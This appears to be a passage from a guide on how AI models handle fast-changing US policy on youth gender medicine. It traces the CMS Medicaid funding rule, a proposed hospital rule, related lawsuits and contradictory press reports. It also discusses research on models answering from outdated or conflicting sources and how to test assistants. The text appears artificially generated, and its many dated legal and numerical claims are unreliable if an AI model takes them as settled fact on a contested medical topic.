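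Reporters also get the dates of events wrong. The Advocate wrote that states sued over the Medicaid rule on "Wednesday" and, in the next paragraph, that they had filed on "Tuesday". The complaint is dated 2 September 2026, a Wednesday. Kozminski reported, in an item dated 12 August, that CMS had published the rule on 13 August.

CMS gives 11 August as the rule's issue date, the Federal Register published the text on 13 August, and the rule took effect on 13 October. A law firm alert, McGuireWoods' *Questions and Answers About CMS’ Final Medicaid and CHIP Funding Restrictions* (2026), gives the effective date as 12 October, probably because someone calculated it from the publication date. Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026) described the rule as effective 60 days after publication, which would be 12 October. In 2026 that was Columbus Day, a federal holiday, which probably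 explains why CMS set the date a day later. An assistant should always copy the effective date from the rule and never calculate it.

### What the Medicaid and CHIP rule requires

To receive federal money, each state runs Medicaid under a state plan that CMS has approved. According to CMS, the rule now requires each plan to specify that the state's Medicaid agency will not pay for these treatments for anyone under 18, and it bars the state from using federal Medicaid money for them. The same two limits apply to CHIP for anyone under 19. According to State of Illinois' *Complaint* (2026), the rule will appear in title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in sections 441.800 to 441.802 for Medicaid and section 457.476 for CHIP.

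The higher age limit applies only to a separate CHIP. An 18-year-old whose state uses its CHIP money to expand Medicaid therefore appears to fall under the Medicaid limit, and so outside the ban. Holland & Knight's wording, "up to age 18 for Medicaid and age 19 for CHIP", leaves it unclear whether the ban applies to an 18-year-old on Medicaid.

States can still pay, but they can't simply keep the benefit in their Medicaid plan and not claim the federal share. McGuireWoods points out that the rule also forbids payment "under the plan", so a state that wants to continue may need a separate programme funded only by the state. Abortion is a precedent, which federal Medicaid money covers only in narrow circumstances and which 21 states use their own funds to cover more widely, according to KFF.

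CMS put Medicaid spending on the treatments at about $31 million in 2023, which KFF calculates was 0.003% of the programme's total. KFF also estimates that about 130,000 young transgender people have Medicaid or CHIP and live in states without restrictions, though only some of them would seek treatment.

CMS spending figures suggest that the six-month continuation for patients already taking cross-sex hormones covers little. *CMS Rule Ends Medicaid, CHIP Funding for Pediatric Gender Care* (McCrear, 2026) reports that $23.8 million was spent on drugs for patients aged 6 to 17 in 2023. Of that, $21.0 million went to puberty blockers, which get no continuation, and $2.8 million, or about 12%, went to hormones.

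McCrear also found that the rule's text contradicts its own table. The table shows federal savings of $138 million over ten years, but the text gives about $175 million for Medicaid. An assistant that quotes either figure should cite the part of the document it came from.

### One rule on five dates

The table shows whether federal Medicaid money could help pay for two patients' treatment. Both live in a state that allows the treatments and whose Medicaid programme covered them. The first patient is 15 on the day of each question and wants to start puberty blockers. The second has taken testosterone since the summer of 2025 and stays under 18 throughout.

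| Date of question | Status of the rule | Starting blockers | Continuing testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Nothing proposed | Yes | Yes |
| 20 December 2025 | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| 20 August 2026 | Final, not yet binding | Yes, until 13 October | Yes, with up to six months more after 13 October |
| 5 December 2026 | Binding since 13 October | No | Yes, until mid-April 2027 at the latest |
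| 1 May 2027 | Binding, if nothing changes | No | No |

The answers are the same on the first two dates, but a good reply on 20 December would add that CMS had published a proposal the day before and that the proposal had not yet changed anything. An assistant that described the proposal as a new rule would have been ten months early.

Press coverage is most likely to mislead on 20 August. Axios' *Trump admin cuts Medicaid funds for youth trans care* (2026) appeared on 11 August, nine weeks before any money stopped. CMS also used the present tense in its press release that day. The title, as cited by AJMC (2026), begins "CMS ends federal Medicaid and CHIP funding", and only near the bottom does the release say that the rule was "scheduled to take effect October 13, 2026". McCrear's headline of 13 October also uses the word "Ends", which was true by then, so a model comparing the two headlines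 could not tell which of them described the present.

By 5 December, the availability of federal money depends on the patient's history. The state can still claim it for the second patient, but not for someone who started testosterone on 20 October or someone who has been on puberty blockers for two years. In all three cases, the state may pay alone.

An answer given in December 2026 about May 2027 has to be conditional, since a court or a new administration decision could change the rules before then. The answer could also change if the second patient turned 18 in March 2027, because the Medicaid limit would no longer apply. Federal money could then be available again in May unless the state itself excludes adults. In a separate CHIP, the limit would last another year.

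### How summaries drift from the text

Under CMS's continuation provision, state agencies "may continue to claim" federal money for "those hormone therapy medications" for up to six months, for patients "actively receiving" hormone therapy. The provision lets states keep claiming the money but gives patients no right to the drugs. It covers only hormone therapy drugs and excludes anyone who starts later.

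The Crowell & Moring alert, which Mondaq republished, includes the limit to hormones in its body but omits it from its opening takeaways. Holland & Knight made a similar mistake in a summary bullet, writing that federal funds continue for "these treatments" while patients taper off "certain interventions". Both mistakes are in the part of the page that a search system is most likely to pass to the model, because a short summary near the top matches a question well.

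None of the law firms' summaries is reliable on every point. McGuireWoods describes the continuation correctly and rules out blockers and surgery, but gets the effective date wrong. The Crowell alert gives the right effective date, but one sentence dates the rule itself to 15 August. An assistant that relied on the best summary alone would copy its mistake. It is safer to take each fact from the rule and use the summaries to find the right passage in its 69 pages.

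Comparing versions also explains why Hall Render and AMCP quoted the rule's definition differently. According to McGuireWoods, CMS replaced "child" with "individual" in the definition when it finalized the rule. Hall Render seems to have quoted the proposed rule's wording in an alert about the final rule.

Page descriptions can also misstate a policy. TIME's page has two descriptions in its code, one for search engines and one for links shared on social media. The first correctly describes a curb on federal funding, but the second wrongly describes the rule as cutting "state and federal funding". A system that stores only the second would tell a family in California that the state could no longer pay for care.

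### Lawsuits and stays since August

KFF wrote on 13 August that litigation was likely, and the Crowell alert described challenges as expected but not yet filed. Both statements became outdated on 2 September, when the states sued in federal court in Massachusetts (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Challenges Rule Attempting to Block Federal Reimbursements for Providers*, 2026).

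The states argue that Congress never gave CMS the power to remove lawful treatments from Medicaid. CMS relies mainly on two provisions of the Social Security Act, which require state plans to serve recipients' "best interests" and keep payments consistent with "quality of care". Georgetown Law's litigation tracker entry, *State of Illinois et al. v. Department of Health and Human Services*, also lists a claim under the Spending Clause, the source of Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money.

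A judge can suspend a rule by staying its effective date. On 16 July 2026, in *City of Columbus v. Kennedy*, a federal judge in Maryland stayed the effective dates of several insurance marketplace provisions in a different health department rule until the court could decide the case. The Federal Register still prints the original dates for those provisions, so an assistant that read only the rule would report them as binding.

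No court order suspending the Medicaid rule had come to light by early December 2026. Georgetown Law gives the status as "Briefing is ongoing", and Oregon Department of Justice's *Medicaid Reimbursement Rule* (2026) lists only the complaint, but both copies date from 6 September, five weeks before the rule took effect, so they can't show what happened afterwards. McCrear's report that the rule was in effect on 13 October is better evidence. The New Hampshire patients' request for a pause was still undecided on 9 November. A week later, Vaca reported that Connecticut and Rhode Island were cutting coverage, which they would have had little reason to do if a court had suspended the rule. Confirming the rule's status on a given day requires checking the court dockets.

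A search for court orders can also return a ruling from a different case. *Mass. Judge Voids Gender Care Ban In Federal HIV Program* (McKay, 2026), published on 19 November, reports the ruling on federal HIV grants, which came from the same federal court where the states are suing over Medicaid. Because the headline mentions a Massachusetts judge, a federal programme and a ban on gender care, a model could easily mistake the ruling for the end of the Medicaid rule. Matching docket numbers is the surest way to avoid this confusion, and the Medicaid case is 1:26-cv-14051.

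### An official text overtaken in a day

A statement in a government document can become outdated almost as soon as it is published. When CMS published the Medicaid rule on 13 August, its preamble, the explanation before the binding text, treated an earlier restriction on private insurance as in effect, according to the Crowell alert. A federal judge struck down that restriction the next day.

The restriction came from a June 2025 rule under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Plans sold on the Act's marketplaces must cover ten categories of essential health benefits, such as prescription drugs. The yearly cap on what patients pay and the ban on dollar limits on coverage apply only to those benefits. From January 2026, the rule stopped plans from treating what the administration called "sex-trait modification procedures" as essential benefits, for patients of any age.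 A plan could still cover testosterone, but without either protection.

Twenty-one states had sued in July 2025 in *California v. Kennedy*. The Act requires the health secretary to match the essential benefits to what a typical employer's plan provides, and to send Congress a report with a certificate from CMS's chief actuary. In *Memorandum & Order* (2026), Judge Gorton writes that he had already told the department the report was due to Congress by 1 January 2026. The department never sent it. Its lawyers didn't mention the requirement in their written arguments, and at the hearing they repeated that it didn't apply. Gorton held the exclusion unlawful and vacated it.

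The judge's reason was purely procedural. He did not decide whether the treatments work, whether typical employers cover them or whether excluding them is discrimination. The department could send the report and try again with a new regulation. The judge upheld four other marketplace provisions.

An upheld rule may still not be in force. HFMA points out that a federal court in Maryland had vacated those same provisions in June 2026. An assistant that read only the Massachusetts opinion would conclude that all four applied. It would have to find the Maryland case to learn that they didn't, and then check whether anyone had appealed that ruling.

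Reports of the ruling can also mislead readers about the past. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Major Court Victory Protecting Gender-Affirming Care* (2026) describes a provision that "would have excluded" the treatments, as if it had never taken effect, but it had been in force for more than seven months. Someone who asks why a marketplace plan did not count a prescription towards the yearly cap in March 2026 needs to know that the exclusion applied then.

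According to HFMA, the department currently can't strip the treatments of essential status as a category, "barring a successful appeal" or new regulations. Coverage still varies with each state's benchmark plan, and Healthcare Dive says the ruling affects only states that allow the care. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment, so by December the dockets of the trial court and of the First Circuit, the appeals court for Massachusetts, should show whether it appealed. Until a tester has checked them, the safe wording is "vacated on 14 August 2026; appeal not checked".

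The decision removed a restriction on marketplace plans. It doesn't help a 15-year-old on Medicaid, because the Medicaid rule, published the day before the decision, is a separate regulation that was not part of Judge Gorton's case.

### Experiments with outdated documents

A model given both a current document and an outdated one may still answer from the outdated one. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *HoH* (2025), a benchmark built by comparing successive versions of texts to find facts that had changed. When they gave models outdated passages alongside correct ones, accuracy fell, and the models sometimes repeated the old facts.

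This result is compatible with the experiments by Fang and colleagues, in which models favoured passages with newer dates. A model can favour newer dates and still fail to detect that one passage has replaced another, particularly if neither passage has a date in its text. Facts in a general benchmark also tend to change all at once, as when one person succeeds another in an office. A rule that is final in August and binding in October is harder to handle, because the old answer stays correct for two months after the new document appears.

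*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of finished answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, such as outdated information or invented details, in 20%. In one outdated answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

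The rate of outdated answers must therefore be below 20%. The broadcasters collected the answers in the spring of 2025, and the products have changed since. But an assistant that can miss the pope's death, one of the most widely reported events of that year, can also miss a change in a state's Medicaid policy, which gets a tiny fraction of the coverage, so it needs to check deliberately whether a policy is still in force.

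### The date check, step by step

Suppose a parent asks on 5 December 2026 whether Medicaid will pay for a 15-year-old to start puberty blockers, and the assistant has retrieved the Axios article of 11 August.

1. **Extract the dates.** List every date on the page and label each with its type from the table above. Ignore dates inside advertisements and page headers, and convert "Tuesday" or "5 hours ago" to a calendar date. The article yields a publication date and an event, both on 11 August. It may yield no effective date, in which case the assistant leaves that field empty instead of filling it with the publication date.
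2. **Find the newest event on the same rule.** Search by identifier, because topic words bring back other rules. The final rule begins at volume 91, page 52406 of the Federal Register. The regulatory number won't do on its own, because the proposal shares it. This step supplies the effective date, 13 October, and the continuation for hormones.
3. **Search for court orders.** Look up the lawsuits against that rule and read the latest docket entries, including those of any appeal. If the answer relies on any other rule, as CMS's preamble relied on the insurance exclusion, repeat the search for that one.
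4. **Compare.** The rule applies if its effective date is on or before the day in question, it hasn't expired or been replaced, and no court order covering that place suspends it. Exceptions have dates of their own. Here the rule passes, and the exception doesn't help because it covers only hormones.
5. **Answer with an "as of" date.** Use the date of the newest evidence about the rule's status, which is often earlier than the day of the answer.

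Assistants are most likely to get the last step wrong. If the newest docket copy in the index is from 6 September, the assistant can write that the rule took effect on 13 October and that the latest court record it found is from September. It can't write "no court has blocked the rule as of 5 December", even if it searched that day, unless it also opened the live docket that day and found no order blocking the rule.

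The assistant also has to check each claim in an answer separately. For this family, the federal claim might be current as of 5 December, while the only evidence on whether their state is paying without federal money is a news report from October. A single date at the top of the reply would make the older claim look as recent as the newer one. The assistant could write: "Federal Medicaid money has not been available for new puberty blocker treatment since 13 October 2026 (court record checked 5 December). In October, your state was reported to be ending its own coverage. Its Medicaid agency can confirm whether that is still the case."

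## Settling conflicting accounts and wording the answer

Checking dates shows which document is newest, but documents from the same week can contradict each other. Over four days in July 2026, news outlets, a campaign group and the federal health department (HHS) gave incompatible accounts of whether HHS had given up a proposed rule on hospitals.

### The proposed hospital rule

To treat patients in Medicaid or in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, a hospital must meet federal "conditions of participation", which are mostly health and safety standards. On 19 December 2025, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Condition of Participation* (2025) proposed a new condition that would bar hospitals from providing what CMS calls "sex-rejecting procedures" to anyone under 18. The American Hospital Association's summary, *HHS announces proposed rules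 prohibiting sex-rejecting procedures* (2025), quotes a definition that covers both drugs and surgery.

The hospital rule would reach much further than the Medicaid funding rule, which limits only what federal money pays for. According to the Federal Register text, a condition of participation applies to every patient in the hospital, including those who have private insurance or pay for their own care. A hospital in Colorado that gave a privately insured 15-year-old puberty blockers for gender dysphoria could lose all its Medicare and Medicaid money. HHS (2025) pointed out in its announcement that nearly all US hospitals take part in the two programmes.

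CMS announced both rules on the same day under similar titles, so an assistant can easily confuse them. It can recognise the hospital proposal by its file code, CMS-3481-P, and its regulatory number, 0938-AV87.

### Four days in July

On Monday 13 July, NPR's *Trump's HHS abandons threat to withhold Medicare and Medicaid funding* (2026) reported that HHS "will not be finalizing" the hospital rule. NPR, the US public radio network, relied on an official document it had obtained. The same day, the Human Rights Campaign, which supports access to the treatments, issued a press release, *After Massive Outrage from Public, HHS Backs Down Over Plan*, that refers to "the rule rescinded today".

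On Tuesday, an HHS account on X denied the report, writing that HHS had "not withdrawn or reversed course" and intended to issue a final rule. The Western Journal's *HHS Denies Backing Off Proposed Rule Banning Medicaid Funds for Hospitals* quotes the denial at length.

NPR revised its story that afternoon. The new version, *Trump's HHS shelves threat to withhold Medicare and Medicaid funding* (2026), replaces "will not" with "likely will not be finalizing". It adds that HHS had not formally withdrawn the rule and that the government's agenda of planned rules listed final action for December 2028.

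On Thursday, the conservative news site the Daily Signal gave a different expected date for the final rule, December 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Takes Step on Rule Barring Federal Funds From Hospitals*, reported that the rule had been missing from the agenda until the government added it with that date on Wednesday afternoon.

Meanwhile, the claim of a withdrawal had spread. The Advocate's *Trump administration caves to public pressure after avalanche of opposition* (2026) credited more than 30,000 public comments with helping to derail the proposal. Sugg went further in the British magazine Attitude, writing in *Trump administration abandons hospital funding cuts threats to trans youth* that HHS "has withdrawn its proposal" after 30,000 comments opposing it. NPR had reported 30,000 comments without saying how many opposed the proposal.

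Errors in the other direction had been online since December. In *HHS Wants to Cut Funding for Hospitals Doing Kid Gender Care* (2025), PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, told readers that hospitals would have to stop providing this care "starting soon", although the label just above that sentence reads "Proposed Rule".

Suppose a parent asks, "Did Trump drop the rule against hospitals treating trans kids?" The table shows what an assistant would probably answer if it retrieved only one of these sources.

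| Source | Likely answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, 13 July | Yes, HHS won't finalise it | HHS was still free to finalise it |
| Human Rights Campaign, 13 July | Yes, HHS rescinded it | HHS had issued no withdrawal |
| HHS post, 14 July | No, a final rule is coming | The post gives an intention and no date |
| NPR, 14 July | HHS has shelved it, perhaps until 2028 | The agenda date reportedly changed the next day |
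| The Western Journal's headline | No, hospitals that operate on minors could still lose Medicaid money | It leaves out Medicare, and the drugs |
| Mitchell, 16 July | No, the final rule is due in December 2026 | Agencies often miss planned dates |
| PolicyRisk, December 2025 | No, hospitals must stop soon | CMS had only made a proposal |

### What the agenda can establish

The Unified Agenda lists the rules that federal agencies are working on. The government released the 2026 edition over the 4 July weekend, according to The National Law Review's *Health Care Rulemakings to Watch in the Trump Administration's Unified Agenda*, which describes the agenda's dates as good-faith estimates.

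The agenda sorts rules into five stages, and NPR found the hospital rule under "Long-Term Actions". The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) defines that stage as rules under development on which the agency expects no regulatory action within 12 months. Withdrawn rules belong under "Completed Actions". The entry was therefore good evidence of delay, and also evidence that HHS had not withdrawn the rule.

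The definitions may also explain the two dates. The agenda's website lists long-term actions separately from active rules and has a separate search for them. Someone who searched only the active rules would have found the hospital rule "missing", even though NPR could see it on the long-term list. If HHS moved the entry to the active list on Wednesday with a new date, NPR and Mitchell were both right when they published. This is an inference, which a tester could check by looking up 0938-AV87 in the agenda.

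Neither date is binding on HHS. The introduction states that agencies may act before or after the dates they list, and that the agenda creates no legal obligation to meet them.

### The answer the records support

The records support four statements, and each rests on different evidence.

- CMS proposed the rule. The Federal Register of 19 December 2025 contains the text, which CMS labelled a proposed rule.
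- CMS had not withdrawn it by mid-July 2026. HHS would have to make any withdrawal, and it denied having done so.
- CMS had not made it final by mid-August, when Crowell & Moring noted that it remained in proposed form.
- The rule is not in force, because a proposed rule binds nobody.

The evidence for the months after August is indirect. Crowell & Moring's *Payers, Providers, And Patients* (2026), the summary of a podcast on the law in this field, covers the Medicaid rule and federal settlements with hospitals on 29 October but mentions no final hospital rule. On 5 November, CMS proposed other changes to the conditions for hospitals. The overview in The National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* doesn't mention these treatments, though that means little because CMS could handle the two matters separately. A final rule that threatened almost every hospital's income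 would have attracted wide coverage, so the lack of any mention is some evidence that there wasn't one.

An assistant answering in December 2026 has reason to search the Federal Register that day, because Mitchell reported that month for the final rule. The rule wouldn't take effect as soon as it was published. A "major" rule, generally one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. If CMS published a major rule on 15 December, hospitals would not normally have to comply before 13 February 2027.

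NPR noticed in July that the HHS press release announcing the proposal had disappeared from the department's website. As with the other deleted federal pages, its removal is poor evidence that the rule itself has changed.

### Copies that outnumber the correction

NPR supplies its stories to local stations, which publish them on their own websites. Stored copies of the story by Simmons-Duffin (2026) from Aspen Public Radio and three other stations have the "abandons" headline and show a last edit within half an hour of publication on 13 July. A copy from the New York station WNYC has the same headline, while Utah Public Radio's copy is the revised version. The other stations may have updated their pages later, but a search system that kept those early copies would find five copies of the first version and one of the corrected version.

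Schuster and colleagues found that models strongly favour repeated text, so a model given all six could easily answer "abandoned". The code of each early copy on the stations' pages contains a canonical link identifying NPR's own page as the original. To avoid this error, a search system can use the link to group the copies, then load the original and read its latest version.

Rewritten stories are harder to group because they share fewer words. The Human Rights Campaign linked to NPR as the basis for its statement but changed "not finalizing" to "rescinded". Sugg quoted the campaign. NPR's document was the only evidence of a change of plan, and NPR soon reported that no withdrawal had taken place. An assistant might still count NPR, the campaign and Attitude as three sources for a withdrawal. Before counting sources, it should trace each claim to whoever first had evidence for it.

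### Four kinds of conflict

The right response to conflicting sources depends on why they conflict.

**One source is outdated.** NPR's two versions disagree because the reporter learned more. The assistant should use the newer version, and it can mention the older one if the user has probably seen it.

**One source is wrong.** The claim "the rule rescinded today" was already false on the day it was written, because HHS had not rescinded the rule. Choosing the newest page wouldn't settle this conflict, since the newest page may be the wrong one. The assistant should leave the claim out, or correct it if the user repeats it.

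Sources that seem to conflict may be about different questions. For example, "the federal rule took effect in October" and "the federal rule is only a proposal" are both true, because they refer to different rules. The assistant should give both statements and name each rule.

**The sources disagree about evidence or values.** CMS and the American Medical Association disagree about whether minors should have access to the treatments. A later document can't resolve this by correcting a date, so the assistant should attribute each position and explain what the disagreement is about.

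In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell such conflicts apart. They collected 458 questions from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators with training in linguistics labelled every set of results and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The annotators found no conflict in 161 sets. Another 115 contained different but compatible answers, 115 contained conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 contained outdated information and 5 contained misinformation.

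The models had to name the kind of conflict and write an answer that suited it, such as a neutral summary of a debate or a direct answer from the newest source. Their answers were generally accurate and faithful to the documents, but often took the wrong form for the conflict. For instance, a model might present an outdated figure as one side of a debate. When Cattan and colleagues prompted models to reason about the kind of conflict before answering, the answers got substantially better but still needed considerable improvement.

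Their annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once, a test that suits this subject well. For example, a person can agree that the funding rule is in force and that the hospital rule isn't, but can't accept both an account that HHS withdrew the hospital rule in July and one that it didn't.

Cattan and colleagues also found that the short snippets in Google's results often lacked the context needed to resolve a conflict, so they gave the models longer passages from the full pages. For example, a snippet from the opening of NPR's revised story would leave out HHS's denial, which comes well below the headline.

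Two features of the study limit how far it applies to youth gender medicine. Misinformation was rare, perhaps because Google demotes poor pages, but the researchers chose their questions and don't claim that the proportions are typical. They also put opinions and research findings in a single category, which includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" A good trial could answer the paracetamol question, so an assistant needs to handle the two kinds of question differently.

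Another 2025 paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* by Han Wang and colleagues, used a test set called RAMDocs that combines ambiguous questions, which have more than one right answer, with false and irrelevant documents. The number of documents supporting each answer also varies. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, matched the correct set of answers only 32.6% of the time with ordinary retrieval. The researchers also tested a method that gave each document to a separate copy of a model, had the copies debate, and used another model to combine their conclusions. On two other test sets, this raised scores by up to 11.4 points for ambiguous questions and up to 15.8 points for questions with false documents.

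The method still worked poorly when some answers had much more support than others. The NPR copies are split five to one, so a builder using such a debate would still need to group the copies first.

### Choosing names for the treatments

HHS coined "sex-rejecting procedures" for what the healthcare industry commonly calls "gender-affirming care", according to JD Supra's *HHS Proposes Medicare and Medicaid Participation Consequences for Hospitals Offering Gender-Affirming Care*. McCrear reports that CMS avoids the industry's term because CMS thinks it "inaccurately describes and characterizes the grave and possibly irreversible nature of these interventions". Both names contain a judgement, since "affirming" implies that the treatment supports who the patient really is and "rejecting" implies that the patient is turning away from a physical fact.

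Either side can object to compromise wording. Supporters can point out that "gender-affirming care" is the usual professional term, so an assistant that drops it has made a concession. Opponents can reply that a profession's name for its own treatment may promote it. An assistant can avoid most of this argument by naming the specific treatment: puberty blockers, hormones or surgery. Both sides already use those words. The Human Rights Campaign, for example, lists all three when it explains what the proposed rule covers.

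Naming the treatment also prevents factual mistakes. "Procedures" sounds like surgery, though CMS uses it for drugs too. When NPR asked about the rule, an HHS spokesperson replied that the administration rejects "ideologically driven surgical interventions on vulnerable children". NPR pointed out that the rule covered all the treatments. A parent who read only the HHS statement could conclude that the rule didn't cover puberty blockers.

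The sentence should also say what the treatment is for. "The rule would stop hospitals giving puberty blockers to children" needs "for gender dysphoria" at the end, because otherwise it would include a seven-year-old being treated for abnormally early puberty.

An assistant will still need the loaded terms in some places. It should give a rule's official title, in quotation marks, so that the user can find the rule. It should also understand questions in either side's vocabulary without correcting the user. If a parent writes "gender-affirming care" or "sex changes for kids", the assistant can answer about the drugs or surgery.

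Verbs need as much care as nouns. "Proposed", "published", "withdrew" and "sued" describe acts that leave a public record, while "caves", "abandons" and "shelves" describe what officials had decided in private. An assistant that had written "HHS has not published a final rule" on 13 July would still have been correct on the 14th.

### Keeping law, evidence and values apart

A single answer about the hospital rule can contain three kinds of claim, each needing its own support.

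Some claims are about law. CMS treats the proposal as a safety standard for hospitals. But Sam Bagenstos, a law professor who was the health department's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that the rule would violate the Medicare Act, which leaves the practice of medicine to the states. An assistant should present that as a lawyer's argument and mention his former job. The Western Journal wrote that opponents had already argued successfully in court against the "proposed regulation", but the ruling it cites concerned executive orders and dates from February 2025, ten months before CMS proposed the rule.

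Other conflicts are about evidence. According to McCrear, CMS called the evidence of benefit for minors with gender dysphoria "of very low quality" in the final Medicaid rule. NPR reported that major US medical groups consider puberty blockers and hormones safe and potentially effective. These reports accurately describe what CMS and the medical groups believe, but they can't replace a systematic review.

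Claims about values concern who should decide on treatment and who should pay for it. The Human Rights Campaign wants patients, families and medical professionals to decide. Representative Mark Harris, a Republican from North Carolina, told a reporter that taxpayers should never have to fund the treatments. Neither position depends entirely on the studies, so neither is evidence about them.

The number of public comments is easy to misinterpret. The Human Rights Campaign counted nearly 20,000 comments from its own members and supporters, which would be up to two-thirds of the total. This shows that the group organised well, but it doesn't measure public opinion or show that the comments led HHS to change its plans.

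An assistant should look for facts that people on opposite sides agree on, because neither side has a motive to invent them. Katie Keith, a Georgetown health law specialist who served under Biden, told NPR that leaving the proposal open discourages hospitals from offering the treatments. Rachel Morrison, of the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, told the Daily Signal that the threat had changed what hospitals do before any rule took effect. The same article cites a count by the health news site STAT of more than 40 clinics in Democratic-leaning states that stopped or paused treatment between January 2025 and January 2026. These changes in what hospitals offer may matter more to a family than the rule's formal status.

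### A poor answer and a better one

The parent's question was "Did Trump drop the rule against hospitals treating trans kids?" A poor answer on 5 December 2026 would be:

> Yes. After 30,000 people objected, the Trump administration withdrew its anti-trans hospital rule in July 2026. Hospitals are free to provide gender-affirming care, which all major medical organisations agree is safe.

A better answer, assuming that the assistant searched the Federal Register that day and found no final rule, would be:

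> The government hasn't formally dropped its proposed rule on youth gender medicine, but the rule isn't in force. In December 2025 the federal agency CMS proposed to bar hospitals in Medicare and Medicaid from providing puberty blockers, hormones or surgery to under-18s for gender dysphoria. News reports in July 2026 said the government had dropped the plan, but the health department denied this and said it still intended to issue a final rule. The Federal Register had no final rule as of 5 December. Some states ban these treatments, and some hospitals elsewhere have stopped offering them, so it's worth asking the clinic.

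The poor answer gets the rule's status wrong and gives an unproven reason for it. It uses one side's label, "anti-trans", as a neutral description. "Hospitals are free" is false in the many states with bans. The last clause answers a medical question the parent didn't ask and claims an agreement that doesn't exist.

The better answer dates the proposal, the reports and the search separately, so the parent can see how old each piece is. It mentions the July reports because the parent has probably seen them. It gives no medical opinions from either side because the question was about the status of a rule. If the parent then asked whether the treatments are safe, the assistant would have to decide how to represent the disagreement.

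### The dispute over balance

Some critics argue that presenting both sides manufactures doubt. Beers made this charge against Google's summaries, and it has considerable force. A reader who sees two positions at equal length may assume that informed people are evenly divided. A small group can create that impression with only one well-placed page, because that page can fill half the answer. Assistants don't usually add a dissenting organisation to an answer about asthma, so adding one here treats these patients differently. A family told that "experts disagree" may also put off a decision while puberty continues, and some of its changes are permanent.

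This argument is weakest where it uses agreement among organisations to answer a question about what studies show. Medical societies can agree that patients should have access to a treatment even when the evidence for it is thin.

Other critics hold that declaring a consensus hides uncertainty. English reviewers rated the evidence on hormones for under-18s as very weak, and a parent about to consent to lasting changes has a strong claim to know that. The sentence "Major medical groups say the treatments are safe" can be accurate and still lead readers to assume that strong trials support it. A declared consensus also leaves out medical bodies that change their positions, as the American Society of Plastic Surgeons did in 2026. If an assistant calls a question settled and a prominent medical body then reverses its advice, users have reason to distrust the assistant's other answers.

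People can also apply this argument selectively. An answer that stresses uncertainty about the benefits of puberty blockers, but not about their long-term harms or the effects of going without them, is as one-sided as one that declares a consensus.

The two camps disagree mainly about which mistake is worse, and that depends on what the user asked. One way to decide is to consider what could settle the question.

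- A document can settle whether HHS withdrew the rule. The assistant should give one answer. "Sources disagree about whether the rule was withdrawn" would manufacture doubt, because the public record answers the question.
- Published statements can settle what medical bodies advise. The assistant should name the bodies, with dates and some indication of their size.
- Better studies could settle what a drug does. The assistant should report how certain the evidence is, including for harms. Here the warning about hidden uncertainty fits best, and a certainty rating tells the reader more than one quotation from each side.
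- Nothing of this kind can settle whether a state should restrict a treatment when the evidence is weak. The assistant should present the main positions in terms their holders would accept, and a majority among doctors doesn't decide the matter.

Many questions mix these kinds. "Should my daughter start puberty blockers?" involves state law, study results, medical bodies' advice and the family's own view of risk. An assistant can take the parts separately, but it still has to put one first. An answer that opens with the American Academy of Pediatrics' support for access will leave a different impression from one that opens with the English reviews, even if the rest is the same. A builder can reduce this effect by fixing one order for all such questions, for example law, then evidence, then advice. Publishing that order also helps, because people on both sides can then criticise it.

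## Testing an assistant on this subject

Testing is the only way to find out whether an assistant's answers are right, even if it was carefully designed. Two people could run a useful test in a few weeks, with 60 questions and about 900 saved answers.

### Choosing the questions

The tester first lists every combination of state, treatment and payer. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, three treatments (blockers, hormones and surgery) and three payers (Medicaid, private insurance and the family) make 459 combinations. A second list covers other countries and advice from medical bodies. The tester draws perhaps 45 questions at random from the first list and 15 from the second, then adds an age, a purpose and a date to each question.

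Picking states at random lets a tester generalize the result to the whole list. A tester who picked them from memory would probably choose the states most often in the news, for which assistants have the most pages to draw on.

Before the first run, the tester uses primary sources to write a dated reference answer to each question. The tester can also add a few questions to check for particular mistakes, but needs to score them separately because they aren't a random sample.

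- "Can my 15-year-old get puberty blockers?" names no state. A good answer asks for it or explains why it matters.
- "What does the new federal ban on youth gender medicine say?" assumes a law that Congress hasn't passed.
- "Can a seven-year-old in Tennessee get puberty blockers for early puberty?" concerns a use that the state's ban allows.
- "Has New Zealand banned new prescriptions of puberty blockers?" will bring up announcements that a court ruling has since overtaken.

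### Wording each question three ways

Each question needs a neutral, a supportive and a sceptical version that ask for the same fact:

- "Can a 15-year-old in Ohio start puberty blockers for gender dysphoria?"
- "My trans son is 15. Can he start gender-affirming puberty blockers in Ohio?"
- "Can doctors in Ohio still start gender-confused 15-year-olds on puberty blockers?"

"No" means the same thing in reply to all three versions. A sceptical version that began "Has Ohio banned" would reverse the meanings of yes and no, so the tester couldn't tell whether the attitude or the grammar had changed the answer.

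The sceptical versions of the questions should also vary in wording. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), researchers looked for bias by changing the names of imaginary patients, and the one apparent pattern they found came from a single name. If every sceptical question used "gender-confused", the test would measure the effect of that phrase.

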